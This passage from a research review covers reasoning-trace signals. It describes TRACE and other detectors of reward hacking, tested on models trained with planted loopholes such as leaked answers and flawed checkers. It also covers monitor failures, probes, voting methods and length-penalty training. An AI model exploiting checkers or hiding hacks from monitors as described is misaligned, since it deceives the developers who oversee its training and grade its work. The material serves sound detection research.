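area = ¼ × (½r₀ + r₂₅ + r₅₀ + r₇₅ + ½r₁₀₀),

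where each r is the average reward at that percentage. For the cheating model, this is ¼ × (0.45 + 0.9 + 0.95 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.95. Both models earn full reward in the end, but the cheating model could have earned most of it without writing anything.

Wang and colleagues compare a model's score with its own average score before training. If that average were 0.5, they would flag the first model and not the second. They reason that an untrained model earns rewards mainly on the easiest problems, which take little work. If the trained model seems to need even less work on harder problems, it has probably found a shortcut.

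The method uses the flawed checker on purpose. If the checker accepts any negative number, a cheating model's forced answers will be negative from the first cut onward, and each will earn a reward of 1. The score is then high even if none of them is right, and the user doesn't need to know the loophole.

### Tests with planted loopholes

To get models that were known to cheat, Wang and colleagues built loopholes into the training themselves.

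| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | The right answer precedes the question, disguised as a problem number | Any negative number passes |
| Code | The prompt contains a working solution and tells the model not to use it | Any program containing "else" passes |

For each task, they trained an honest model without loopholes. They then trained others with a loophole until their reward exceeded the honest model's.

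A model trained this way may still solve some problems properly, so the researchers used counterfactual tests to label each answer. When the loophole was a leaked answer, they replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and checked whether the model failed. When the loophole was a flawed checker, they regraded the same answer with the flaw removed. An answer counted as a hack if it earned the reward only with the loophole in place.

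They compared TRACE with monitors, which are language models that read a trace and look for signs of cheating. The monitor for mathematics had 72 billion parameters and the one for code had 32 billion, so both were much larger than the 3-billion-parameter model in most of the detailed results. The paper scores detectors by F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are hacks (precision, P) with the share of hacks that the detector flags (recall, R):

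F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

In one test, the 3B model answered some problems with a leaked answer and some without. On mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0, while the monitor leveled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. TRACE also outperformed the monitor when only part of the mathematics training data had a loophole, with an F1 above 0.8.

F1 depends on how common hacks are, so these numbers are harder to interpret than an AUROC. If half the answers are hacks, a detector that flags every answer has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. Compared with that baseline, the mathematics result is excellent and 0.6 on code could be poor.

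Raw length didn't separate the cheating model from the honest one when Wang and colleagues followed both through training on mathematics problems with leaked answers. The models' average trace lengths changed in similar ways, while the TRACE score rose sharply in the cheating model and stayed flat in the honest one. The comparison used averages for whole models, so length could still carry a little information about individual answers.

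Length would also have worked in one case where TRACE couldn't. A 1.5B model trained with the "else" loophole stopped writing a trace altogether, so TRACE had nothing to cut.

### What a monitor can still catch

The monitors failed most clearly when the hack took almost no work. With the negative-number loophole, a model could solve the problem as usual and then put a minus sign in front of the result, so the reasoning looked normal.

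Wang and colleagues also made some leaked answers harder to use, for example by replacing 12 with 3 × 3 + 3. Models took longer to learn these hacks but eventually earned almost full reward. The 72B monitor was much better at catching the harder ones, because the model had to write out the calculation. Reading the trace therefore seems to work best on hacks that take several steps, which leave evidence in the text, while measuring effort seems to work best on hacks that take none, which show up in the forced answers.

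*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding only final answers favors a shortcut, in which the model guesses an answer and then checks whether it fits. A model that tries many candidates may write a long trace, and its forced answers would probably stay wrong until it reached the right candidate. TRACE would then give the model a low score, as if it had derived the answer.

The researchers also used TRACE to look for unknown loopholes. They sorted answers into two groups by score and asked a language model what distinguished them. The model correctly identified the leaked problem numbers, but the researchers had already told it in the prompt that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question. Finding a loophole that nobody had described in advance would be a harder test. Sorting by score did help, since the model didn't make the same discovery when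 the groups were based on the monitor's labels.

### Retests and cheaper versions

Other researchers have found TRACE useful but less consistent. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. The tests used an open hint ("A Stanford professor thinks the answer is..."), a hidden hint, and a biased checker, such as one that accepts any multiple of 5. TRACE's AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 on mathematics and from 0.60 to 0.76 on code. One model's three mathematics scores for TRACE are identical to those for a different method in another table, which may be a copying mistake. The other two models' mathematics scores have a similar range (0.77 to 0.95).

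The weaker results on code fit the original study. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest that longer answers make it harder to tell what a model has settled on. When forced to answer, a model may need to give only a single number for a mathematics problem but a complete working program for a coding problem.

Their own method, ConfLens, doesn't need a checker. After each step of the trace, it forces the model to begin an answer and measures the entropy of the first token, which is low if the model strongly favors one token. ConfLens did about as well as TRACE on mathematics and slightly better on code, and it was about 15 times faster because it doesn't sample eight answers at every step. However, it assumes that the first token reveals the answer, which is less likely when the answer is a program than when it is a multiple-choice letter.

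Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, also use no checker. They compare each forced answer with the model's own final answer and record the earliest cut at which at least four of five agree. They gave a 3B model 50 GSM8K problems twice, once normally and once with the right answer as a hint. The median point of agreement was 73% of the way through the trace without the hint and 3% with it. The measure separated the two sets of runs with an AUROC of 0.878. This rose to 0.931 on the 40 problems the model solved both times, so the measure wasn't simply detecting wrong answers.

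However, the hint stays in the prompt when the model has to answer early, so a model that would have worked out the problem with more time could still repeat the hint. The experiment therefore shows that an answer was available, not that the model relied on it. TRACE provides better evidence because Wang and colleagues' honest model was given the same disguised answers and still earned little reward until it had worked through the problem.

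TRACE was also weaker early in training, when catching a hack would be most useful. When Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) repeated the leaked-answer test on mathematics in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, TRACE's F1 was at most 0.53 in the early steps, before hacking became dominant. Their own method calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make a given trace more likely, then groups traces that require similar changes. A strong language model inspects 16 examples from each group to decide which group contains the cheating traces. This method's F1 was about 0.8 on code and on multiple-choice logic questions, compared with about 0.6 for TRACE.

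### Early answers without cheating

A model can also reach its answer early without reward hacking. Boppana, Ma and colleagues studied this in *Reasoning Theater* (2026) using two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They tried to predict each model's final answer from partial traces in three ways: forcing an early answer, having another language model read the text, and training a probe on the model's internal activity.

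On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the reader of the text reached similar accuracy only later. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe gave the eventual answer a probability of at least 90% from start to finish. None of these questions had a planted hint. The model apparently recalled the answer and then wrote reasoning anyway, which Boppana and colleagues call performative reasoning.

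On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose along the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning on hard questions may also have been unnecessary.

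Easy questions are a serious problem for any detector based on early answers. If the model recalls the right answer, its forced answers earn full reward wherever its reasoning is cut off, and its TRACE score is close to 1, just like a cheating model's. The problem may grow as models improve, because Boppana and colleagues could generally decode the answer earlier in larger models.

Unnecessary checking also raises the score. Suppose a model works out the answer after 300 tokens, and its forced answers earn no reward before that point and full reward after it. If the trace ends at 400 tokens, the area is 0.25. If the model then checks its answer for another 600 tokens, the area is 0.70, although reaching the answer took the same effort. TRACE measures effort relative to the length of the trace, so it depends on length. Wang and colleagues suggest correcting for this by comparing the trained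 and untrained models on clean questions, but they didn't test the correction.

Guessable answers cause a different problem. On a question with four options, a random guess earns an average reward of 0.25 with no reasoning, and a model that has learned which options are usually right can do better. Wang and colleagues saw models rely less on their traces after training on multiple-choice questions and on a logic puzzle with a small set of possible answers. Such a model may be exploiting the format, but we can't tell from its early answers whether it guessed well or knew the answer.

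The planted loopholes are also simpler than those a developer is likely to encounter, and the baseline fails if the untrained model already exploits them. Wang and colleagues expect that penalizing high TRACE scores in training would lead models to hack in ways that score low.

### When the answer depends on the trace

Early answering tests whether a model needs the rest of its trace. Another test is to put a mistake into the trace and see whether the answer changes. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions with at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. The table shows how often the final answer was wrong.

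| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma usually reached the right answer on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, even after a false step. On BBH, the hardest of the three benchmarks for Gemma, the false step changed the answer far more often. Differences in the type of mistake don't explain the gap, because only 6.5% of Gemma's GSM8K answers became wrong when Jia and Mu used the same style of false statement there as on the other two. Within MMLU, where the format never changes, the share of answers that became wrong ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for questions on global facts.

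A wrong number matters most when the rest of the solution uses it. Changing a number led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on a set of harder arithmetic problems. This comparison makes the effect look especially large, but on two other BBH tasks, true-or-false logic and counting objects, the same kind of change led to errors in only 16% to 19% of cases.

Some of the BBH errors are also grading mistakes. Two people reviewed a random sample and found that the false step had caused an error in 24% of the BBH cases, compared with 44% according to the original labels. The BBH rate was still higher than the rates they found for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%).

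The pattern is less clear for R1-Distill, the only reasoning model of the three, which recovered from most false steps on every benchmark. For this model, Jia and Mu kept only solutions with at least four steps, which left the easier MMLU subjects underrepresented, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the others. Still, together with Boppana and colleagues' results, the experiment suggests that models depend more on their traces when a task is hard for them. A high TRACE score is therefore stronger evidence of cheating on a problem that the same model can't normally solve without reasoning, and is close to uninformative on a problem it finds easy.

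### Deep-thinking tokens

Early answering measures effort by how far the model has progressed through its reasoning trace. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the computation behind each token. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers and normally converts the last layer's output into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can apply the same conversion to the output of earlier layers to estimate roughly what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there.

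Chen and colleagues compare each layer's probabilities, p, with the last layer's, q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

D = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q),

where H is entropy. D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A token "settles" at the first layer where D is 0.5 or less. If that happens in roughly the last 15% of layers, it counts as a deep-thinking token. In gpt-oss-120b, which has 36 layers, this means layer 31 or later. Words such as "and" often settle early, while the number after an equals sign tends to settle late.

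The deep-thinking ratio is the share of a trace's tokens that settle this late. Chen and colleagues sorted answers into five groups by ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups. Over 32 combinations of model, effort setting and benchmark, the average correlation was 0.69, compared with −0.59 for trace length. The two measures are closer than their opposite signs make them look, since preferring shorter traces gives +0.59. Correlations across only five groups can also be large by chance.

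A selection test gives better evidence that the ratio carries information that length doesn't. The researchers drew 48 attempts at each problem from gpt-oss-120b and took a majority vote among half of them. On AIME 2025, voting among the shortest half gave 87.3% accuracy, while voting among the half with the highest ratio in the first 50 tokens gave 94.7%. Because the researchers measured the ratio over the same 50 tokens in every attempt, the length of the full trace couldn't affect it directly.

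It is less clear whether the ratio measures effort. In one pair of answers from the paper, the wrong trace had 27,724 tokens, of which 13.9% (about 3,850) were deep-thinking tokens. The right trace had 3,725 tokens, of which 19.0% (about 710) were deep-thinking tokens. The model worked harder on the right answer if effort is measured by the ratio, but more than five times as hard on the wrong one if it is measured by the total.

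The ratio also falls when gpt-oss-120b runs at a higher effort setting, even though accuracy improves. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its work over more tokens, and warn that the ratio might not be comparable between models or settings. Anyone using a cutoff would have to set a separate one for each model and setting.

They didn't test the ratio on reward hacking, although Wang and colleagues propose trying it. The result isn't obvious. Copying a leaked answer may take little work in the later layers, but writing a convincing solution that has to end at a particular number might take a lot.

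### Reading the model's internal state

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether an intermediate answer in a trace was correct. They split each trace wherever a phrase such as "wait" or "double-check" started a new attempt, then gave the probe the model's internal activity at the end of each part. The probes' AUROC was generally above 0.7 when the test questions resembled the training questions, and above 0.9 for R1-Distill-32B on AIME.

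The models often kept writing after the probe indicated with high confidence that they had the right answer. Ending R1-Distill-Llama-8B's reasoning at that point saved about 24% of its tokens on MATH, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. This is more evidence that a trace can be longer than the answer required.

But the probes didn't always work on other tasks. One trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.80 on MATH but only 0.56 on a set of logic questions. A probe for correctness also wouldn't catch a model that copies a leaked answer, because the answer is right.

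Detecting the hack itself usually takes labeled examples of hacking. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains its classifier on the internal activity of one harmless model and one trained entirely on reward hacks, then applies it to models trained on a mixture. *HACKTRACE* (2026) reports a within-problem AUROC of 0.998 for its best detector on code generation. A much simpler classifier with 22 features scored 0.985 on the same data, so those hacks may have been fairly easy to recognize. TRACE is less accurate on code, but it doesn't require examples of the hack beforehand.

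## Can the signals tell people when to trust, stop or retry?

A signal that ranks answers well doesn't always lead to better decisions. Its value also depends on how common bad answers are and on what someone can do about a flagged one. A retry may repeat the error or replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose an alarm catches half of bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. The table shows what happens with 10,000 answers.

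| | 30% of answers are bad | 1% of answers are bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad answers flagged | 1,500 of 3,000 | 50 of 100 |
| Good answers flagged | 700 of 7,000 | 990 of 9,900 |
| Alarms that are right | 68% | 4.8% |
| Unflagged answers that are bad | 19% | 0.6% |

When errors are common, as on hard exam questions, a flagged answer is worth checking. Someone who checks all 2,200 flagged answers finds 1,500 errors, compared with about 660 if they checked the same number at random. But almost a fifth of the unflagged answers are also wrong, so the lack of a flag is not a good reason to trust an answer.

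For rare misconduct, such as occasional reward hacking, the second column is more realistic. Anyone who acted on every alarm would be wrong about 19 times in 20. The alarm could still narrow a search, since checking the 1,040 flagged answers would find 50 cases, compared with about 10 in a random sample of that size. The alarm would have to flag only about 0.5% of good answers for half of its flags to be right. Its error rates also have to come from tests on misconduct, because a signal that catches half of ordinary mistakes may catch a much smaller share of deliberate misconduct.

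### Voting among the first to finish

Comparing several attempts at one question avoids the need for an alarm threshold. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule called short-m@k. The model starts k attempts in parallel, and the software stops the rest as soon as m of them finish reasoning. It then picks the most common answer among the m finished attempts, breaking any tie in favor of the shortest trace.

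To see whether shorter attempts were better, they drew 20 attempts per question from four models and compared the shortest, a random one and the longest. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics competitions with 30 problems each, leaving out attempts that ran out of tokens.

| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
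| R1-Distill-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

On GPQA-Diamond, the shortest attempt was at most 4 points better than a random one, and for DeepSeek-R1 it was slightly worse.

Using only the first attempt to finish worked well on a small budget. For the Nemotron model, it matched the accuracy of a plain majority vote with up to 40% fewer tokens. With more attempts, the plain vote was more accurate for three of the four models. Voting among the first three to finish was more reliable, beating the plain vote at every token budget on the mathematics problems and taking up to 33% less time. For DeepSeek-R1, the accuracy gain was about 4 points at 100,000 tokens per question.

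A later test only partly reproduced this. Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (*Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*, 2026) wrote their own version of the three-attempt rule because the original code wasn't available. On the same three competitions, their version beat the plain vote with QwQ-32B but lost to it with R1-Distill-32B, by a margin that grew with the number of attempts. Differences in prompts or grading might explain the disagreement. The time saving is more reliable than the accuracy gain, although Parascandolo and colleagues note that it can shrink when a machine lacks the memory to run all the attempts at once.

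### Regenerating the end of a trace

Iwase and colleagues use a different test, which they call prefix consistency. They cut each trace after 75% of its tokens, have the model write the rest again, and check whether it reaches the same answer. On a set of hard science questions called FrontierScience-Olympiad, gpt-oss-120b reproduced its right answers 66.0% of the time and its wrong ones 22.3%.

Prefix consistency had a within-problem AUROC of 0.54 to 0.80 across 20 combinations of model and benchmark. It was the best signal tested in 15 of them, ahead of stated confidence and DeepConf. The comparison doesn't include trace length, which requires no extra computation and scored in the same range in Mallappa's audit of a smaller model. It is therefore unclear how much information regeneration adds beyond the token count.

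To use the signal in a vote, the researchers count both the original answer and the regenerated one. In the strongest version, an answer that returns gets a weight of 1, while two different answers get 1/8 each. If a question has only two possible answers and the number of attempts is unlimited, the right answer wins when its share of the original attempts is greater than

r_wrong / (r_right + r_wrong),

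where r_right and r_wrong are the rates at which right and wrong answers return. With the rates above, this is 0.223 / 0.883, or about 25%, while a plain vote needs more than 50%. Hard questions tend to be less favorable than this average suggests, because right answers return less often on them.

The gains in accuracy varied. With a million tokens per problem, Ministral3-14B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 53.3% with a plain vote to 59.5%. gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on the science questions rose by only about one point, from 49.5%.

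The token savings look larger, but they depend on how much of a plain vote's benefit is wanted, because a plain vote gains its last fraction of a point very slowly. To get almost all of the benefit, the weighted vote needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, and up to 21 times fewer. On the science questions, a plain vote with gpt-oss-120b needed 2.5 million tokens per problem to get 99% of the benefit, and prefix consistency cut this by about 95%. Getting 75% of the benefit took only 45,000 tokens, and prefix consistency cut that by about a third.

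The weighted vote can also use more tokens than the plain one. This happened with Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, where the model was already right on 90% of its single attempts. Regenerating part of a trace also requires the full text and a way to restart the model in the middle of it, so the method can't be used with models that hide their reasoning.

### When weighting leaves the vote unchanged

Althoubi found no benefit from weighting votes by confidence. The study tested seven methods on eight models and five benchmarks, 280 combinations in all. Six methods each used one signal, such as trace length, hedging or token probability, and the seventh used a learned mixture of all six. Each vote combined eight attempts. After correction for the number of tests, no combination was significantly better than a plain majority vote. Even without the correction, only five looked significant, fewer than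 the 14 expected by chance.

The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote in 98.5% of 65,576 decisions. In the other 1,010, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Even if the plain vote had been wrong every time in those cases, weighting would have raised overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. With so few changed answers, the tests had little chance of detecting a small gain. The result therefore shows that the weights rarely changed the vote's answer, which can happen even when a signal ranks answers well.

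One reason is that the majority is usually right already. Another is that a reasoning model's wrong answers tend to agree with each other. With reasoning on, two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B to the same MATH-500 problem were identical 51% of the time, compared with 38% with reasoning off. A signal would have to point very strongly to the right answer to overcome a wrong majority.

Weighting and filtering can also give different results with the same signal. Suppose five attempts answer 12 and three give the correct answer, 15. If the signal gives the wrong attempts a weight of 0.6 and the right ones 0.9, the totals are 3.0 and 2.7, so 12 wins. A filter that keeps only the three attempts with the highest weights would choose 15. Althoubi's result covers only weighting, as Althoubi notes, so it doesn't contradict Hassid and colleagues. It also doesn't cover prefix consistency, which adds new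 answers to the vote. Filtering can also save tokens by stopping unfinished attempts, whereas Althoubi's weights apply only after all eight attempts have finished.

The more direct challenge to the result comes from Parascandolo and colleagues, who did find gains from weighting votes by length. Their weight starts as

w = 1 / (1 + eᶻ),

where z is the number of standard deviations by which a trace is longer than average. A trace one standard deviation below average has a weight of 0.73, and one equally far above has 0.27. The method then adjusts the curve as it goes, treating the majority's answers as if they were correct. Over three groups of tests, its average accuracy was 1.8, 1.9 and 5.7 points higher than a plain vote's. However, the plain-vote figures behind the 5.7-point gain come from an earlier paper, so part of the gain could come from different prompts or grading. In the researchers'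 own runs on the three mathematics competitions, length weighting still did best on average for both models. It may therefore help a little on hard mathematics, where votes are closer.

Weighting or filtering attempts cannot recover an answer that the model never gave. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) took a majority vote over 16 attempts at each of 150 competition problems. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the attempts only 43% of the time.

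### Retrying, continuing or starting again

Ma and Zhang also tested what happens when new responses can overrule the vote. A "rescue" changes a wrong answer to a right one, and a "regression" does the opposite, so

change in accuracy = (rescues − regressions) / number of questions.

Researchers generated eight new responses and replaced the original answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one. More reasoning from the same model rarely changed anything. Having the model write programs and run them worked better. When at least six of the eight programs had to agree, this method corrected 2.59 wrong answers per 100 questions and made no correct answers wrong.

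A more accurate model could correct as many as 9 answers per 100, but the weaker model's vote then added little. Using the stronger model alone was more accurate than combining the two, or the difference was too small to tell which was better.

Singal found something similar on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object appears in a photo. Keeping only the 62.7% of responses with the most reassuring traces raised accuracy from 71.0% to 93.8%. Most of that gain came from removing responses in which the model hadn't committed to an answer, since it was already right 91.1% of the time when it did commit. The version without reasoning reached 96.7% when it answered the same share of questions.

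Whether more tokens would help depends on the model. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gave two small models fresh attempts at mathematics problems under different token limits. As the limit rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, the share of problems that Ministral-3 solved in at least three of four attempts rose from 0% to 79%, while Gemma-4 E4B's share stayed between 10% and 12%. Either kind of model can produce a trace that reaches the limit, so the trace's length alone doesn't show whether raising the limit would help.

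People also have to choose whether to continue a partial trace or start over. Continuing was better in all nine cases that Bulut could compare at the same total number of tokens, but those traces had already proved likely to lead to a right answer. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) looked at failures and found that 89% of the reasoning errors in four models involved an early wrong commitment that dominated what followed. Its method restarts from the point where the trouble seems to begin. Continuing therefore makes sense only for a promising trace, which people would have to distinguish from a trapped one before the answer is known.

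Early signals may not show people which attempts to stop. Bulut reconstructed a published method that predicts success from a model's internal activity in the first few tokens. After four tokens, its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but its AUROC within a problem was 0.496, about chance. The method had only learned which problems were hard, so it couldn't help people choose which attempt at a problem to stop. In Mallappa's audit, stopping attempts when token confidence dropped did no better than running fewer attempts.

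### Why cutoffs don't carry over

Any rule for accepting or rejecting a single answer needs a cutoff. Althoubi fitted the mixture of six signals on one family of models and used it to estimate the probability that another family's answers were right. The table shows the calibration error on benchmarks not used for fitting.

| Fitted on | Applied to Gemma-3 | Applied to Olmo-3 | Applied to Qwen3 |
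| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3 | 0.148 | 0.343 | 0.142 |
| Olmo-3 | 0.264 | 0.097 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3 | 0.189 | 0.097 | 0.099 |

In the worst of the six transfers, using Gemma-3's mixture instead of Olmo-3's own raised the error on Olmo-3 from 0.097 to 0.343. The estimated probabilities were off by about 34 percentage points on average, so a rule such as "accept anything above 80%" would no longer work as intended. The ranking was still good, with AUROC falling only from 0.870 to 0.837. Using Qwen3's mixture on Olmo-3 caused no loss, but a user couldn't know that without marking some of Olmo-3's answers.

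The best length cutoff for a model can differ between test sets. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, the best limit tested for Qwen3-8B was 10,000 words on AIME 2024 and 12,000 on AIME 2025. On both tests, accuracy was lower with an 8,000-word limit than with no limit. The reported accuracy can't simply be the share of traces within the limit that were correct, because then more than 100% of the traces between 8,000 and 10,000 words would have to be correct. The study probably averages over questions and counts questions with no traces within the limit as failures, which would explain why a tight limit lowers accuracy so much.

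Differences in difficulty also make a single length cutoff unreliable. In Hassid and colleagues' tests, R1-Distill-32B's right answers to the hardest third of the mathematics problems averaged 14,400 tokens, while its wrong answers to the easiest third averaged 13,700. A cutoff applied to both groups would tend to reject right answers to hard problems before wrong answers to easy ones.

One remedy is to set the cutoff using a sample of graded answers to questions like those the model will face. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) does this for stopping a trace early. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, such as the share of early-stopped answers that may be wrong, and the method uses the sample to set a cutoff that should keep errors within that rate with high probability. A second cutoff determines when to give up on questions the model seems unlikely to solve within its budget.

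### What to do with only a token count

Someone who sees only token counts can compare each one with earlier counts for the same model, effort setting and type of task. If they have also graded a few hundred of the answers, they can see whether unusually long traces are wrong more often, and by how much. If so, the longest traces are a sensible place to start checking by hand.

Long reasoning alone isn't a reason to reject an answer. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reports that on several artificial problems, GPT-5.2's reasoning grew in proportion to problem size while its accuracy stayed near perfect. Input size is therefore worth recording alongside reasoning length.

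When an answer matters, asking the question several times and comparing the answers is usually more informative than looking at the token count. Agreement among the final answers was the strongest single signal in Althoubi's study, and on benchmarks outside the fitting data, the mixture of six signals was no better on average than agreement alone. Checking agreement requires no access to the reasoning trace, but it uses several times as many tokens.

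Different models can also check each other. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models was unanimous on 85% of MATH-500 problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right. On GPQA, only 76.9% of the unanimous answers were right, because the models sometimes made the same mistake. Questions like these need a check that doesn't depend on another model's answer, such as running a calculation or looking up the fact.

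## What happens to the signal when models are trained to be brief?

Developers train models to write shorter traces mainly because tokens cost money and take time to generate. As a side effect, this training can change how well trace length indicates trouble. A model that used to write 10,000 tokens when it was stuck might learn to stop at 2,000 and guess. It might instead learn to skip needless checks on problems it has already solved, which would make the remaining long traces a more reliable sign that the model is struggling.

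### A price on every token

The simplest method adds a length penalty to the reward:

reward = c − λL,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the trace length in thousands of tokens, and λ is the price of a thousand tokens. Shorter attempts earn more on average when the tokens they save are worth more than the accuracy they lose. The break-even price is

λ = (accuracy of long attempts − accuracy of short attempts) ÷ thousands of tokens saved.

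The table shows three made-up problems.

| Problem | Long attempts | Short attempts | Break-even price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy, with needless checking | 98% right, 4,000 tokens | 97% right, 1,000 tokens | 0.003 |
| Hard, rarely solved | 30% right, 12,000 tokens | 8% right, 1,000 tokens | 0.02 |
| Solvable with careful work | 95% right, 4,000 tokens | 35% right, 1,000 tokens | 0.2 |

A length penalty of 0.01 favors shorter traces only on the easy problem. A penalty of 0.05 also favors giving up early on the hard problem. If the easy traces had no padding to remove, a penalty of 0.05 would shorten only the hard ones. At 0.5, the model earns the most reward by rushing all three problems.

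*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters using a length penalty that was too high, at 0.005 per token, or 5 per thousand. After 50 training steps, the average response on GSM8K had shrunk from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. By the formula, the average reward still rose, from about 0.15 to 0.21.

Even a small length penalty can still push a model to shorten its reasoning on hard problems when developers use GRPO, which compares attempts at the same problem and usually rescales the differences in reward. Suppose two attempts are both wrong, one after 2,000 tokens and the other after 4,000. Their rewards differ only because of the penalty, and rescaling turns any gap, however small, into +1 for the shorter attempt and −1 for the longer one. The same happens when both are right. The pressure to be brief is therefore strongest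 on problems that the model always solves or never solves.

*Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026) argues that because stronger models are right more often, more of their training signal comes from length, and many methods can shorten their traces further only by losing accuracy. Its method, which concentrates the shortening on easy problems, cut total tokens by over 30% across six benchmarks without a systematic loss of accuracy. Training like this widens the gap in length between easy and hard problems, which could raise the pooled AUROC of trace length without helping anyone choose among attempts at the same problem.

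### Aiming for the shortest correct answer

ShorterBetter, the training method from Yi and colleagues, sets a separate target for each problem. The model makes eight attempts, and the target is the length of the shortest correct one. Each attempt then earns

reward = α × c − β × |length − target|,

with α set to 1 or 2 and β to 0.001 per token. Suppose α is 2 and there are only four attempts: right answers after 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, and wrong answers after 1,000 and 6,000. The target is 2,000, so the right answers earn 2 and −1, and the wrong ones earn −1 and −4. The slow right answer earns no more than the quick wrong one.

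If every attempt is wrong, the target is their average length, so the model gets no general push toward shorter failures. When Yi and colleagues used the shortest failure as the target instead, training collapsed within 100 steps, even though they still rewarded right answers.

They trained R1-Distill models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The 7B model's traces became 62% shorter on average, while its accuracy rose by 7.1 percentage points on mathematics and fell by about half a point on other tasks. On AIME, the average length fell from 11,382 to 5,288 tokens and accuracy rose from 36.7% to 53.3%. That gain is only five problems out of 30, and the 16,000-token limit probably cut off some of the original model's answers.

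The comparison also doesn't show whether the gain came from brevity or just from more reinforcement learning. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) retested ShorterBetter alongside plain GRPO. The table gives average accuracy and length on seven mathematics benchmarks. The last column shows the paper's method, ICR, which gives extra reinforcement to the shortest correct attempt at each problem and has no length penalty.

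| Model | Before training | Plain GRPO | ShorterBetter | ICR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-7B | 55.6%, 7,624 tokens | 60.6%, 7,384 tokens | 61.1%, 5,144 tokens | 61.7%, 6,448 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.4%, 8,809 tokens | 69.5%, 5,689 tokens | 60.9%, 3,302 tokens | 71.3%, 4,716 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.9%, 9,250 tokens | 70.6%, 5,998 tokens | 65.3%, 4,075 tokens | 71.7%, 5,133 tokens |

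Plain GRPO accounts for nearly all of ShorterBetter's accuracy gain on R1-Distill-7B, and ShorterBetter lowered accuracy on the Qwen3 models. Plain GRPO also shortened the Qwen3 traces by about 35% without any length penalty, probably because training cut responses off at 8,192 tokens. Developers can therefore make a model briefer without adding a length term to the reward.

ShorterBetter also changed what the traces contained. Yi and colleagues had a Gemini model sort the sentences of each MATH trace by purpose. The share of tokens used for checking and self-correction fell by about 14 percentage points, and the share used for alternative approaches by about 4. Someone who had set a cutoff for hedges or self-corrections on the original model would have to set a new one.

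### Budgets stated in the prompt

Other methods let the user choose the length. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a model to follow a token budget given in the prompt, rewarding it both for answering correctly and for keeping to the budget. Their 1.5B model was more accurate than GPT-4o when both reasoned at the same length.

The Korean company NAVER also used this method, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025). The company added an instruction such as "Think for maximum N tokens" to its training prompts, with N ranging from 1,024 to 16,384. The first 300 or so training steps used L1's "exact" reward, which favors traces close to the budget. About 100 more steps used the "max" reward, which encourages the model to finish under budget when it can.

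If a model trained with the exact-length reward uses the requested 4,000 tokens on every question, the token count depends only on the user's request and gives no information about the answer. Under the maximum-length reward, the model can still finish easy questions early, so length can still vary with difficulty or doubt. ShorterBetter falls between the two because its target depends on the problem but pulls every attempt at that problem toward the same length.

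### Equal lengths or less padding

Training a model to be brief can raise or lower AUROC. Suppose the trace lengths of seven answers give an AUROC of 0.75, and training changes the lengths but not which answers are right.

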